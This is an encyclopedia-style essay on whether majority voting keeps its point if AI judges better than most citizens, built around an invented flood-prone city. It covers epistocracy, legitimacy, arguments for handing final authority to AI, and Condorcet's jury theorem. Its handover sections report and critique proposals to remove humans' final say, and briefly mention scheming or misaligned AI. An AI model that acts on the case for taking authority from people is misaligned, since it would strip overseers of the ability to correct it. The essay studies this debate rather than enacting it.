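# Democratic control and AI judgement: whether a majority can still govern itself when AI decides better than most people

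## Majority rule, expert rule and rule by algorithm

Political philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance disagree about what should happen to voting if AI becomes better than most citizens at judging public questions. Some argue that voting would lose its purpose and that AI should make the decisions. Others reply that being right does not give anyone authority over other people, or that engineers could build AI systems to represent what a majority wants. Much of the dispute is older than AI, as philosophers have asked since Plato whether those who know most should rule.

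In an invented city on a tidal river, about one resident in twenty lives in a low riverside district that floods. The city can afford to build a flood barrier or to buy the district's homes and move the families to higher ground, but not both. An AI system forecasts floods and building costs better than nearly every resident. How much of the decision should the city leave to it?

### The forecast and the choice

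Part of the decision depends on how often the river will rise above a given height in the next fifty years, what the barrier will cost to build and maintain, and how many homes will flood even with it in place. Nobody knows the answers to these factual questions yet, but events will eventually show whose forecasts were good.

Other parts of the decision concern what matters. The residents have to weigh the loss of a neighbourhood against the money that moving it would save. They have to decide what risk of drowning is acceptable, and whether people living now should pay for protection that will mostly benefit people born later. Measurements of the river cannot settle these questions. The AI system's record consists of forecasts, so it is not enough to show that the system would choose better between the barrier and the move.

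In practice, it is hard to separate predicting outcomes from judging which option is best. If a system ranks options by the expected cost of flood damage, a flooded villa counts for more than a flooded cottage, so the ranking already contains a judgement about whose losses matter. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook on the subject, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no established science for choosing a government's goal function, the quantity a system should maximise or minimise. They add that a single goal may be a gross simplification of what a society wants. These objections apply much less to a system that only predicts water levels than to one that announces the best option.

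### Who decides, and on what ground

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of collective decision-making in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. Under majority rule, the simplest version, everyone has one equal vote and the option that most voters support wins. In the city, the residents hold a referendum. If the city instead required two-thirds support for any project, the rule would favour leaving the district as it is. Majority rule does not favour the status quo in this way, which is one reason theorists connect it with treating people as equals.

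Under a technocracy, technical experts decide. In the common, weaker form, elected officials set the goals and experts choose the means, as when an independent central bank sets interest rates to keep prices stable. The city council might order its engineers to bring flood deaths close to zero at the lowest cost, and the engineers would choose between the barrier and the move.

Epistocracy is rule by those who are more likely to decide correctly. Their power is based on their better judgement about the whole decision, including its goals, so an epistocracy needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote. The city would be an epistocracy if only residents who passed an examination on flood risk and public finance could vote. *The Threat of Algocracy*, by the legal philosopher Danaher, follows Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in not limiting the word to rule by a permanent elite. It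 also applies the word to a group whose judgement is better only on a narrow set of questions, for a short time, or when its members work together. A panel of river pilots and insurers with the final say on this one project would count.

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, "individually or collectively". The word "collectively" makes the definition demanding. The city's forecaster is better than nearly every individual resident at forecasting floods and costs. To qualify, it would also have to be more likely to get the whole choice right than the residents voting together or any panel they could assemble.

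Algocracy is a different kind of category because it describes how a system of government works, whoever has the final say. Danaher uses the term for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions and help to process and communicate it, which structures and constrains how people take part. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, who argued that markets steer behaviour through prices, bureaucracies through laws and regulations, and algocracies through algorithms. Danaher uses the word neutrally and does not mean that machines seize power for their own ends. The city could hold an ordinary referendum and still be partly an algocracy if planning software had first screened twelve possible schemes and dropped ten, including one to raise the houses on stilts. The residents would choose freely between the remaining two, but few would know that stilts had been an option.

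### Advice, override and sole control

How much power an AI system has also depends on what people must do before its output takes effect. Danaher borrows three categories from the debate about military drones. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select targets and fire by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises it. Danaher applies these categories to tax enforcement, where software might pick people to audit only when an official asks, sort the data continuously and issue summonses that officials can decline to carry out, or run the whole process.

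In the flood case, an advisory system would publish its forecasts and perhaps a recommendation, and the residents or the council would vote. A system that decides subject to override might choose the barrier, and its choice would stand unless the council reversed it within sixty days. A system that decides alone would sign the contracts. A handover means giving AI systems the final say over public decisions, on the assumption that the systems are aligned with human interests.

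There is no sharp line between these arrangements. A council that has accepted every recommendation for ten years is only formally in the loop. The sixty-day override is of little use if no councillor can tell a good forecast from a bad one. Danaher raises this difficulty about systems too opaque for people to follow.

AI already helps governments to allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies, as Pournaras and colleagues observe. Some citizens would go further. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% among Chinese respondents, 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. The survey predates the public release of ChatGPT, and respondents could have supported replacing "at least some politicians"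 while still wanting humans to be able to override any AI decision.

### What makes a decision legitimate

Whichever way the city decides, it will force something on people who disagree. Moving the district means compulsory purchase and, for families who refuse to leave, eviction. Building the barrier means taxing people who live on the hills. A decision procedure that coerces people needs legitimacy to exercise authority rightfully.

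The word "legitimate" also has a descriptive use. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when its participants believe in its authority. Most philosophers ask instead whether its power is justified, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Surveys in which majorities favour AI politicians can help show whether people would believe in the authority of such politicians, but not whether their power would be justified.

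On an instrumental account, a procedure is legitimate to the extent that it produces good results, so democracy has value only as a means to good decisions. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall judge institutions by how closely they approach an ideal egalitarian distribution, and accept unequal political power if it brings society closer to that ideal. Voting can also produce good results, so the account does not automatically favour experts or machines. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, which he explains by the reason elections give politicians to respond to the needs of the poor. African Americans obtained many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. An instrumentalist in the flood city would therefore compare the AI system with the vote on results of this kind as well as on forecasts.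 If the system did better, the instrumentalist would have no reason to keep the referendum.

Procedural value is the value democracy has because of how it decides, whatever the result, and a pure proceduralist considers nothing else. Thomas Christiano locates this value in public equality. He argues that where people disagree and are all prone to bias, an equal say lets each person see that the others treat them as an equal. On this view, no gain in forecasting accuracy makes up for the lack of a vote. David Estlund objects that a coin toss is fair too. If the city tossed a coin to choose between the barrier and the move, every resident would have the same influence, namely none. Proceduralists answer that voting is fair in a way that a coin toss is not, because it gives weight to each person's view.

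Danaher prefers a mixed account, in which both the procedure and its results count, because each pure account permits too much. If only results mattered, an inquiry could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty made its findings more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a city could knowingly choose a disastrous flood plan so long as it had treated everyone with respect. The mixed account fits common intuitions better than either, but its defenders must say how much accuracy would justify how much loss of participation, and there is no agreed answer.

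### Whose self-government

Defenders of democracy also appeal to autonomy, which can be personal or collective. Personal autonomy is a person's control over their own life, and collective autonomy is a people's power to set and revise the terms on which it lives. If the residents vote to clear the riverside district, the city exercises its collective autonomy, but a family that wanted to stay loses much of its control over its own life. Conversely, an AI system might find every family a house they like better than their old one, without the residents deciding anything collectively.

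Some theorists try to derive collective autonomy from personal autonomy. Carol Gould argues that because laws and institutions shape everyone's life, people control their own lives only if each has an equal voice and vote in shaping those laws and institutions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument seems to require unanimity. Residents who voted against the barrier live under terms that other people set, and taking part in the vote does not by itself give them a share in the majority's autonomy.

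Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a majority vote can bind those who lose because citizens vote on what the common good requires, and a properly conducted vote reveals it. The losers learn that they were mistaken and correct their opinion, so the law that binds them is their own will. But if a vote binds the losers because it reveals the common good, the judgement of an AI that identifies the common good more reliably would seem to bind them at least as well. Rousseau would have refused to replace the vote with an AI, since he held that nobody can represent another person's will and that laws need the active participation of citizens. That premise is separate from the claim that votes reveal the common good, and his case for voting over rule by AI would rest mainly on it.

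Douglas Rae gave the losers a different reason to accept majority rule. If each person is equally likely to favour either of two options, then over many decisions everyone can expect to get their way more often under majority rule than under any other rule. The riverside families do not fit this assumption. On questions about their own district they are one in twenty, they know which side they will be on, and they may lose every time. Theorists call such a group a persistent minority. Handing these decisions to an AI system would replace one outside power with another. The families can at least try to persuade their neighbours before the next vote, but whether they could persuade an AI system would depend on how its designers had built it.

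Collective autonomy includes the power to revise decisions, which matters if a majority wants to give its power away. John Locke thought that a people could choose a monarchy by majority vote. By the same reasoning, the residents could vote to let the AI system settle all flood questions, and the vote would be an exercise of collective autonomy. How much collective autonomy they kept afterwards would depend on whether they could reverse the decision.

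### Earlier versions of the idea

Plato complained that politicians in a democracy win office by appealing to people who cannot think well about difficult questions, so that poorly worked-out ideas guide the state. He wanted philosopher-kings with the wisdom and moral character to govern. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in which every rational adult would have at least one vote and people with more formal education would have several. The political scientist Robert Dahl later criticised at length what he called guardianship, or rule by a class of superior knowers. According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Dahl thought that human beings could not in practice meet the demands on a guardian's knowledge and virtue, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost observes that a superintelligent system, one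 far more capable than any person, might appear to meet the demand for knowledge. The question would then be whether Dahl's critique rests on human limitations or on something about government itself. The demand for virtue would remain, because a system's ability to forecast floods well is not evidence that it has good will towards the people in the riverside district.

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 short story "Franchise", set in 2008, a computer named Multivac replaces the election. It selects one American, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, as Voter of the Year, questions him, and combines his answers with its other data to work out who would have won. Muller finishes the day proud that the citizens have exercised their franchise through him, although nobody, including him, has voted for a candidate. Multivac differs from a philosopher-king because it predicts what the people would have chosen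 rather than judging which policy is best. Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, sees a step towards Asimov's world in the start-ups that now sell "AI polls", which use language models such as ChatGPT in place of human respondents.

The flood city could use AI in Plato's way, to find the right answer, or in Multivac's way, to find out what its residents want. If an AI system came to judge the whole choice better than most residents, would their combined vote still contribute something? If not, would that matter, given that a vote may have value apart from its accuracy? Could AI representatives, which speak, negotiate or vote for a citizen or a group, keep the city self-governing, or would residents, like Norman Muller, only answer questions from which a machine works out the result?

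## The argument that voting loses its point

The case for letting an AI system settle the flood city's choice has the same form as an older case for letting the best-informed citizens settle it. David Estlund analysed the older case, and Danaher restates it in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others by a standard that does not depend on the decision procedure, and people ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision procedures against those outcomes.
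2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
3. If there are such people, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
4. So in any society, decision procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with this group.

Estlund himself rejects the conclusion because he denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. But instrumentalists who defend democracy have to explain why those who would get the best results should share power with everyone else.

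The first step is too weak to make the argument work. Someone with a mixed account of legitimacy can accept it and still reject the third step, because the participation lost by moving power to the experts might matter more than the improvement in outcomes. The argument works only if outcomes are all that matters, or if they matter so much that nothing else could outweigh them.

### Putting an AI in the expert's place

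The claim about an independent standard stays the same when an AI replaces the experts, since it does not mention who judges.

In Estlund's version of the argument, every society already contains better judges, whereas the AI version depends on a system that engineers may or may not build. AI could already be better at forecasting floods, and become better at judging housing policy much later or never. The gap could also be wider, since well-informed citizens are only somewhat better judges than their neighbours and an AI system might one day be much better. It would have no house in the riverside district to protect, and it would never have been through an eviction. To meet Donahue's definition, it would also have to judge better than the voters as a group, and the errors of many independent voters can cancel out.

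Good judgement alone does not support the third step, the transfer of authority. A human expert with power may use it for personal gain. With an AI system, the corresponding worry is alignment, since the system could identify exactly what would be best for the riverside families and still work towards something else. One might also suspect that the people who programmed the system would be the real rulers. Danaher replies that this would bring back rule by a human elite, with the old objections to it, and that some systems may become too complex even for their programmers to understand.

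### Useless votes and the final say

The argument could support two conclusions. The weak one is that most people's votes add nothing to the quality of decisions. The strong one is that most people should lose the final say.

If the flood city's residents vote on every scheme but always follow the AI system's recommendation, their votes add nothing, because the city would build the same barriers and clear the same streets without them. But the votes also do no harm, so the weak conclusion gives the city no reason to abolish them except the cost of holding them.

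A defender of the strong conclusion must also claim that the residents would sometimes overrule the system, and would be wrong when they did. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pseudonym of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, makes this claim in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* by analogy with chess. If an amateur could veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, Carlsen's play would not improve. Similarly, if an AI makes better decisions than people, it will usually be right when the two disagree.

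The analogy works because an amateur who objects to one of Carlsen's moves is almost always wrong. But someone can be the worse judge overall and still be right in many of their objections. Suppose a system gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. If the council overrules it ten times, and four of those decisions were mistakes, the council corrects four and spoils six, which leaves 93 right. If it overrules the system only five times, and three of those decisions were mistakes, 96 are right. A council that would do much worse on its own can therefore improve on the system if more than half of its vetoes correct mistakes. The rate can be lower if the council vetoes only decisions that might be disastrous.

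Even if every veto did harm, the strong conclusion would also require the premise that the final say belongs wherever it would produce the best decisions. Instrumentalists accept this premise, but proceduralists do not.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected this argument in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees expected people to hand authority to superintelligent systems and thought that in many cases they should. Amodei called it absurd to attribute this view to him. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Being Against Handoverism*, a commentary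 on the dispute, quotes more of his statement, in which he doubts that autocracies make better decisions than democracies but says he would reject autocracy even if they did. He says the same argument applies "word for word" to governance by AI.

Mills reports that supporters of handover often compare it to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. The comparison supports a limited transfer of power, because crash statistics measure something nearly everyone wants to avoid and the passenger still chooses the destination. In the flood city, it would be a reason to let the system operate the barrier's gates, but little reason to let it decide whether the riverside district should exist.

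### Brennan's case against incompetent voters

Philosophers argued for taking power away from people with poor judgement before AI was a possible replacement. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant out of spite, most people would say that the court had no right to enforce the verdict. Voters also impose their decisions on people who never agreed to bear the risk, so Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions. He thinks most voters fall short of this standard because a single vote almost never changes a national result, which leaves them little to gain from studying the issues or questioning a comfortable prejudice.

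Brennan argues that incompetent people have no right to rule others, and that the choice between democracy and epistocracy should depend on which works better in practice. He avoids the inference that Estlund rejects because he does not claim that knowledgeable people have a right to rule because they know more, but he still has to show that some epistocracy would work better. The schemes he discusses include an exam on basic political facts for would-be voters, extra votes for people who pass such an exam, and a council of knowledgeable citizens who could veto laws but not make them.

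Critics object that exams favour some social groups. In American surveys of political knowledge, white respondents score higher on average than Black respondents, men higher than women, and the rich higher than the poor. An exam would therefore produce an electorate that was whiter, richer and more male than the country. That seems unfair to the people excluded, and it might also make decisions worse, because those who passed might know more about the constitution but less about how eviction affects a family. Exams also invite suspicion because officials in southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests there.

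Brennan answers that the gaps in knowledge are a symptom of earlier injustices, such as bad schooling, which governments should correct directly. He also cites evidence that people mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country, not for their own group, and points out that people can want to help their group without knowing which policies would help it. Under another scheme he discusses, everyone could still vote. Voters would also take a knowledge test and state their sex, race and income, and statisticians would estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been well informed. This would correct for the demographic differences that the statisticians measure. Estlund's version of the objection is harder to answer, because he suspects that people who qualify as competent may share biases that nobody has identified.

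Giving an AI the final say would avoid part of this objection. Everyone would lose the vote together, so no better-educated class would rule the others. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automated decisions can also protect minorities from officials' hidden prejudices. Danaher does not endorse that argument, because designers can introduce their own biases when they turn a public task into computer code. The worry about who would write the exam therefore also applies to who trains the system.

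### An AI on the ballot

The blogger Scott Alexander made a liberal case for handing government over to AI in October 2026. He sees the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. On this view, citizens have no special interest in being governed by someone who resembles them. Alexander argues that cities would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people do, and he sees no reason in principle to treat legislators or presidents differently.

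Alexander imagines an American presidential election in 2028 with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned AI on the ballot. The AI is more intelligent than its rivals and cannot lie. It wants nothing for itself, takes advice from people wiser than it is on some subject, and has thought carefully about when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public. Its policy views are also closer to the reader's than any other candidate's. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it. He expects many people to answer that the AI would turn out to have some hidden flaw, and he thinks this avoids the question. He compares the AI with real politicians, whose failings he believes cause deaths. The AI presidency is one of five proposals in his essay, where he also imagines AI soldiers loyal to democracy and a parliament of AI representatives.

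He requires that the AI be aligned and that human interests come first, which distinguishes his position from the view that AIs should replace people regardless of the effect on human interests. The constitution would also need an amendment allowing an AI to stand for office.

Many people who dislike the idea of rule by AI might still vote for the AI candidate in Alexander's example. That would not show that voting has lost its point, because the voters judge for themselves that the AI is the best candidate and can vote it out at the next election if they change their minds. The strong conclusion would require them to accept the AI even if they had voted for someone else.

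The example also leaves out disagreement about values. An AI whose policies are closest to one voter's own cannot be closest to everyone's, since some voters already agree almost completely with a human candidate. The comparison with rubbish collection has the same weakness. Residents agree on what a rubbish collector should do, but a legislature decides which services there will be and who pays for them. Alexander could reply that human politicians also make these choices for people who disagree with them, and often make them badly. That is a good reason to let an AI compete with them for the job on the same terms.

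### The case for handover

Bentham's Bulldog goes further than Alexander in a guest essay for Forethought, which researches how the arrival of advanced AI could go well. He argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality and revise their values as they learn. Developers might make AIs more virtuous than people, since they can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution shaped human character. AIs would also be more intelligent and could decide quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

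His best argument is about moral error. He quotes Evan Williams's challenge to name one society, other than our own, that did not systematically oppress some group, fight unnecessary wars or torture prisoners. He argues that it would be suspicious if the present generation were the first to have made no comparable mistake. He suggests that people today may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, and that people in the future may neglect conscious digital minds. The victims of such mistakes often have no vote, so a majority that keeps the final say can go on harming them.

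This is also why he does not think AI advice would be enough. People tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the remaining errors are the ones they most resist correcting. People who become convinced that eating meat is wrong often keep eating it. If an AI advised a city to spend heavily on wild animals, the city would probably ignore the advice.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most critical decisions to AIs. First, there must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, either from research into their internal workings or from good conduct in important situations where they could have misbehaved. Second, they should be skilled at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help check by judging whether they are better than the best humans. Third, they should be willing to change their values in response to new evidence. Fourth, their preferences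 should change only for good reasons, which he says is not yet true of current systems. Fifth, they should be vastly more intelligent than people. Sixth, they should have done well in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then been consulted on most high-stakes decisions for a period. If a handover comes early, he would ideally like humans to have a legal process for taking back control.

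He relies mainly on examples to support the premise that the final say belongs wherever it would produce the best decisions. Children cannot vote, and nobody thinks that research on cancer treatments needs the approval of people who know nothing about cancer. He calls it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, but he does not try to settle the question. The examples do not settle it either, because children will get the vote when they grow up and cancer researchers work towards a goal that patients share.

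His second defence is that the benefits would be large enough to outweigh the harm of disenfranchising people. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could one day be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. The argument depends on digital minds being conscious and numerous, and on AIs being more likely than humans to care about them. Even if all of that is true, it applies much more to the distant future than to a decision about a flood barrier. One compromise he suggests would leave humans in control of the solar system, where the flood city would still hold its referendum, and let AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe.

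He also suggests giving conscious AIs the vote, so that they would eventually outnumber humans and make nearly all decisions. That would be majority rule with a larger electorate. It would rest on the claim that AIs have interests that deserve representation, whether or not they judge better than people.

Some people expect a handover without wanting one. Teslo's critical essay *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent superintelligence but saw no alternative. He was more afraid that everyone would die. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks handover is probably inevitable in the long run, because competition will favour those who let AIs decide. If so, people have good reason to prepare for it and try to shape it, but it would not follow that they should welcome it or bring it forward.

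### Whether there is a right answer

Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, but there may be no such standard for the parts of a public decision that depend on values. If there is no fact about whether the riverside neighbourhood matters more than the money it would take to save it, an AI cannot be better than people at discovering it, and the first step of the argument fails for that part of the decision.

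People who deny that there is any standard will find it hard to explain how a majority that votes to keep slaves has made a mistake. A more modest version of the objection is easier to defend. Almost everyone in the city wants fewer drownings and lower taxes, so they share a standard for judging plans that do better on both, but they may not share one for plans that do better on one and worse on the other.

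Bentham's Bulldog replies that handover makes sense whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the AIs should find and act on them; if not, they should work out a compromise among the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would become totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare. 30% would hold some version of the person-affecting view, on which creating extra happy people is not in itself a moral improvement, and 20% would think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level. The AIs would then decide as if these groups held seats in a parliament in those proportions.

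But someone has to choose how this imaginary parliament makes decisions. Under simple majority rule, the totalists would be deadlocked whenever the other two groups combined against them. If each group instead controlled a share of resources, every group would get something. The choice between these rules is itself a question of value. A defender could say that the AIs should use whichever rule people would choose on reflection, but people might still disagree after reflecting.

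The reply also changes the AIs' task to predicting what people would accept on reflection, and to do that they have to start from what people value now. The residents' views are then evidence about the right answer, although the AIs might collect that evidence through interviews instead of a vote.

Bentham's Bulldog offers a further reply to people who do not want to be governed by moral truths they find alien, arguing that people have reason to pursue whatever they would care about after better reflection. In the same way, someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop even if they do not know about the poison, because they would not want to drink if they knew. The analogy is imperfect because learning about the poison helps the drinker stay alive, which they already wanted, while moral reflection might change what a person wants. Someone who doubts that there are moral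 facts has little reason to give up their present aims for the ones they would have after reflection.

### Checking a better moral judge

Even if there are right answers about values, it may be impossible to tell whether an AI has found them. The city can check old flood forecasts against what the river did. People could check moral judgements this way only if they already knew the right answers, and then they would need the AI less. Experts cannot supply those answers where they disagree. According to Bentham's Bulldog, the best world by critical-level standards might have only about 1% of the value that totalists think possible, while the best world by totalist standards might be actively bad on a critical-level view. An AI that adopted either theory would look badly mistaken to people who held the other.

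*Can AI do philosophy?*, a follow-up essay by Bentham's Bulldog, responds to this objection. He points out that people seem to know many things they cannot verify, for example that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. He adds that evolution did not select humans for skill at philosophy, yet they acquired some, and AI developers could aim for that skill directly. He then describes two ways of building AIs whose moral judgement people could trust.

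The first, which he calls the escalating ladder, relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached, until the AIs were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. If several lines of AIs developed this way reached the same conclusions, that would be some evidence that the conclusions were true.

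The ladder could fail without anyone noticing. If each round of grading has a 90% chance of picking out better philosophy, independently of the others, the chance that ten rounds in a row all do so is only about 35%. Graders who reward convincing arguments may also end up selecting AIs that are good at convincing them. A discussion on Forethought's podcast raised the possibility of the opposite mistake, in which graders reject moral conclusions that seem weird to humans and so lock in something mediocre. In the same discussion, the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires. Bentham's Bulldog himself concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

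Under the second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. Some might give more weight to intuitions, and others to simple theories. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the moral questions to the most accurate. They wouldn't need to know the right moral answers in advance, but the plan assumes that the rules that work best in those subjects also work in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that they might not, since answering moral questions may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with.

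A more direct test would use moral questions that people now regard as settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. Failing would disqualify an AI, but passing would not show how it would judge the mistakes people are still making, because it might only have absorbed present-day opinion from its training data.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at "maybe 60%", and gives no date. He thinks AIs would probably come closer to the right answers than humans even if they did not find them. This more modest claim is easier to support, because people can spot some faults in reasoning without knowing the right answer. They can check whether an AI contradicts itself, gets its facts wrong or ignores how many people a decision affects. If a system avoided these faults, its view on whether to move the riverside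 district would deserve consideration. But these checks cannot establish whether it gave the right weight to the neighbourhood, and the case for overriding a majority that disagreed with it would depend on that.

Any check also has to continue over time. Danaher points out that people may know at first why a group of experts deserves their trust, then forget the reasons and keep deferring to the group anyway. The residents could do the same with an AI system that passed every test in the year they adopted it.

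## Whether a system that beats each voter also beats the majority

An AI system could judge better than every resident of the flood city and still be right less often than the residents voting together. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet showed that many mediocre judgements can combine into a very good one, a result now called the jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

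The theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is better. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, p, of picking the better option, called the voter's competence, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that voters are independent, so knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

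For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which more than half are right. With three voters of competence 0.55, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may easily land mostly on the wrong side, but over many tosses the right side comes up more often.

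At the same competence, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. These percentages, and the later ones for the flood city, are this report's own calculations from the published formulas. The system in the earlier veto example gets 95 out of 100 decisions right. It is far more accurate than any one of these voters, but a majority vote of about 270 of them matches it, and a majority vote of a thousand easily beats it.

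A competence of 0.55 can be enough for a majority to choose correctly. An electorate would have that competence if one voter in ten knew the answer and everyone else tossed a coin. The coin-tossers would split almost evenly, so the informed tenth would decide the result. This works only if the guesses are random. If a misleading headline led the guessers to favour the worse option by 56 to 44, that option would win.

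The theorem also assumes that one option is better, which is doubtful for the parts of the flood decision that depend on values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which each person votes on which option is better for them, and the right result is the one that is better for most people. If residents usually know their own interests, a large vote will usually find that result. An AI that forecasts floods very well might know less than a riverside family about what they would lose by leaving. But the variant ignores how much each person gains or loses, so it would count clearing the district as correct if that left 95% of residents slightly better off and ruined the rest.

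### How many voters the AI is worth

The city could combine the AI and the vote by counting the AI's judgement alongside the residents' and giving it extra weight. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with five independent judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong judge alone, because the weaker judges have too much influence. The best rule follows the two strong judges when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they do not. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, so much weaker judges can still improve on the best judge's decisions.

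Shapley proved the general rule in 1979, and Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it in 1982. If both options are equally likely to be right at the outset, the most accurate way to combine independent judges is to weight each one's vote by

log(p / (1 − p)).

The odds that the judge is right are p / (1 − p), which is 19 to 1 for the AI and 11 to 9 for a voter of competence 0.55. When a judge favours an option, this multiplies the odds that the option is the better one by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94 and that of 11/9 is 0.20, so the AI's judgement carries as much weight as the votes of about 15 such voters.

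If fourteen residents all disagreed with the AI, the city should still follow the AI, but if fifteen did, it should follow the residents. In a referendum with 1,001 independent voters, the AI would decide the outcome only when the margin was smaller than 15 votes. This would cut the share of wrong decisions from about seven in ten thousand to about three. With 101 voters, the AI matters much more because it is right more often than their majority. The AI alone is right 95% of the time, and the weighted vote is right about 96% of the time.

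The best judge therefore makes the others redundant only if that judge's weight is greater than all the other weights put together. In Shapley and Grofman's smaller example, three people have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best judge should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 0.65, a simple majority of the three becomes the most accurate rule.

The rule can also allow for one mistake being worse than the other. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) includes the decision maker's preferences in the calculation and shows when a simple majority, rule by the expert, a weighted vote or a special majority is best. If a city thought that demolishing the riverside district by mistake was worse than building a needless barrier, it would require more than a bare majority of the weighted votes to demolish the district.

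All this assumes that the city knows how competent everyone is. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) describes a way to estimate competence without knowing the right answers, by scoring how often each person agrees with the majority. This works reasonably well for independent voters. But if most residents make the same mistake, anyone who avoids it gets a lower score, and that might well be the AI.

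### Errors that voters share

Real voters are not independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other in the polling station, but the residents of the flood city still read the same newspapers and remember the same dry winters. If the last serious flood was forty years ago, most of them may underestimate the danger. Asking more residents would then mostly add people who make the same mistake.

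Suppose that residents' competence averages 0.55 but varies from one decision to the next, because the evidence they share is sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The model behind the following figures draws the competence for each decision from a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation just under 0.05 (the parameters are 54.45 and 44.55). On any one decision, all residents have that competence and vote independently.

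This gives a correlation of 0.01 between whether one resident is right and whether another is, which would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two people. Learning that a neighbour is right raises the chance that a resident is right from 55% to 55.45%, but the effect on a large vote is much greater.

| Number of voters | Majority right if voters are independent | Majority right if the correlation is 0.01 |
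| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 76% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| Growing without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 84% |

With this slight correlation between voters, the majority's accuracy stays well below the AI's 95%, however many people vote. To meet Donahue's definition of AI epistocracy, a system must beat the voters as a group. It would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to beat 1,001 independent voters, but 85% would be enough to beat the correlated voters.

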